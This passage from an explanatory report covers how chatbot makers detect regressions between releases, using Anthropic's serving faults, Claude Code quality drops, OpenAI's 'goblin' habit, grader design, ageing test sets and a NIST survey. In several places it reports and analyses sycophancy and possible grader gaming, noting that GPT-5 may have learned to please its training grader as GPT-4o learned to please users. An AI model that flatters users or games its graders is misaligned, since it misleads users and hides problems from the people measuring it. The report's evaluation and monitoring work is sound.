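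The compiler fault affected how the serving software selected tokens (words or parts of words). A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to find those tokens, and a workaround from December 2024 happened to hide an error in it. In August, engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. The method then sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain configurations. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. As in Waymo's August release, a new component exposed a problem in an old one.

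#### Why Anthropic's checks missed the faults

Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and deploys changes to a small group first (a staged release). The tests did not detect the decline users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Small faults are also hard to distinguish from chance variation in benchmark scores. Suppose Claude normally solves 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 tasks. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of those fail, the score drops to about 79.4%, but chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 percentage points. If the benchmark runs on a separate, correctly configured server, the fault would not lower the score at all.

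Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and only opened an investigation late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. The three faults overlapped and affected different platforms at different rates, so users' reports contradicted each other. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not see many of the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

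Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working servers from broken ones. It decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and now checks for out-of-place characters before deploying a change. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one and planned tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations.

#### What counts as a release

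The name "Sonnet 4" referred to the same trained model throughout, so a chart of failures by model version would have grouped the good answers of 4 August with the bad ones of 31 August. To identify a release, the maker also has to record the serving software, its configuration, the type of chip and the system prompt, much as the factory vehicle's records include its sensors and speed limit. The maker has to attach this record to each answer, because two people using Sonnet 4 in the same minute could get answers from differently configured servers.

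Anthropic counted the affected requests but did not measure the harm. Most of it was probably wasted time, but the fault that inserted Thai characters into responses could also produce a serious error, such as a wrong digit in a medication dose.

### Two cases from 2026

Claude Code got worse again in March and April 2026 for three reasons, none of which was a change to a trained model, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

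- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the agent reasons by default, so that it would respond faster. Its tests had shown slightly worse results, which it considered acceptable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A programming error repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
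- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. Several weeks of testing had found no regression. Engineers then removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

These faults also show that a company can miss problems in a product its own staff use. Many Anthropic employees were using a different build of Claude Code from the public one, and two unrelated experiments made the deletion error hard to reproduce. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the public build, and it runs a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt.

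Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, detected the decline by counting the agent's actions. According to InfoQ (2026), she analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but it describes similar symptoms. Such a count is a useful leading indicator because nobody has to judge whether each answer was right.

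OpenAI used a similar method to trace a harmless habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's responses, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The habit grew over several releases, and no test score dropped in a way that pointed to a cause. When OpenAI divided its traffic by user settings, it found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". The word was about 78 times as frequent per response under that setting as elsewhere. Training had rewarded creature metaphors under the "Nerdy" setting, and the habit had spread to responses without it.

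OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so it had the habit too. A company that develops several releases at once has to check whether a fault it has just fixed is also in the upcoming ones. Counting words is also possible only when someone suspects a particular word, and no particular word indicates sycophancy.

### Fixed tests and frozen graders

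A maker can compare two chatbot releases by giving both the same prompts, as the factory vehicle's maker does by replaying the same scenes. OpenAI did this in October 2025 with the 15 August and 3 October versions of ChatGPT's default model. Both were called GPT-5, so the dates tell them apart. The comparison included new tests on mental health and on unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot.

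Makers then usually have another language model score the thousands of replies. To validate a grader that looks for factual errors, OpenAI had people check the same claims and found 75% agreement, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Its researchers inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors than the people did. This supports using the grader, but it also means that human judgement is an unreliable standard for testing one.

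Changing the grader can hide a regression. In the invented example below, the share of sycophantic replies rises from 5% in the old release to 8% in the new one. The old grader catches 60% of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. A newer grader catches only 40% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

| | Score from the old grader | Score from the new grader |
|---|---|---|
| Old release (5% sycophantic) | 4.0% | 2.5% |
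| New release (8% sycophantic) | 5.7% | 3.7% |

If the maker changes the grader and the chatbot together, the measured rate falls from 4.0% to 3.7% although sycophancy has risen by more than half. Either grader would show the rise if the maker used it for both releases. The maker should therefore freeze the grader, including its instructions, and keep the old replies so that it can rescore them when it eventually needs a better grader.

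A frozen grader becomes less useful over time, because a new model may flatter people in ways the grader misses. Training a model on the grader's scores can make this worse. OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, and the main model then scored 0.052 on a fixed test, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. It is encouraging that the two measurements agree, but if OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, GPT-5 may partly have learned to produce replies that the grader scores well, as GPT-4o learned to produce replies that users liked. People could check this by judging a fresh sample of replies.

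#### How test sets age

Models eventually pass nearly everything in a fixed test. OpenAI found that its standard test for forbidden content no longer gave a useful signal and introduced a harder one. If a release fails 5 of 1,000 prompts and the next fails 10 different ones, the failures have doubled. But even if the two releases were equally good, the newer one would have at least 10 of the 15 failures about 15% of the time.

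OpenAI built the harder test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such a test is good at measuring progress on known weaknesses but poor at finding negative flips, because a new release cannot break a case that the old one already failed. The same limitation applies to testing on errors that users have reported. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's safety report for an interim update, covers such errors along with several tests on mental health. A maker also needs a random sample of ordinary conversations that the old release handled well.

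Outsiders have trouble tracking a model over time even when its maker publishes results. In its July 2026 report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that its figures for older models come from recent versions of them and may differ from those in earlier reports. This makes sense for comparing two models today, but readers cannot simply combine the reports into one long record. The blogger thezvi complains in *GPT-5.6* that changes in method have made many of the measurements incompatible with earlier ones. OpenAI could solve much of this problem by publishing one release's results under both the old and new methods.

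Safety test results also depend on settings. In August 2026, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, because most people use the model that way. The results may not hold at higher settings.

### The NIST survey and the missing standard

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST as NIST AI 800-4, surveys what makes this kind of monitoring difficult. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, another had 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and the largest had 157 participants. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' statements, taken from NIST staff notes, and excerpts from the papers.

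Rao and colleagues divided monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides consistent service, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. Human interaction came up more among workshop participants than in the papers, which Rao's team takes as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. Sycophancy belongs in this category, and one participant asked how to monitor it.

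Many of the problems they list also appear in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. Makers lack trusted guidelines for monitoring, agreed baselines and thresholds, and reliable data on which answers were correct. They struggle to detect drift, track performance over long periods and combine logs from many servers. Monitoring can also intrude on users' privacy. Feedback is hard to collect because many people ignore pop-up surveys, and those who respond may mostly be unhappy. Complaints can therefore make a chatbot look worse than it is, and thumbs-up ratings can make it look better.

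Rao and colleagues also name a lack of tools for systematically comparing models, but their evidence is thin. It is mainly a participant's question about how to assess a model's competence when several alternatives are possible, which may have been about choosing between products rather than comparing releases. The survey records what experts consider difficult, but it does not measure how many companies monitor their systems or how well they do it.

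No safety standard appears to require the maker of a general-purpose chatbot to compare safety indicators from one release to the next. UL 4600 covers vehicles, and the EU's monitoring duty under Article 72 applies only to high-risk systems. The NIST survey supports this conclusion, since its participants and papers repeatedly mention the lack of monitoring standards. But the survey was not a clause-by-clause check of existing standards, and its literature ends in June 2025, so a narrower or more recent requirement may exist.

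Makers therefore largely decide for themselves which regressions are acceptable. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's main model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on tests for threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. Its researchers reviewed the sexual content and judged it low in severity, and OpenAI released the model with a promise to improve in both categories. Publishing the comparison was good practice, but outsiders had no preset limit against which to judge the decision to release it.
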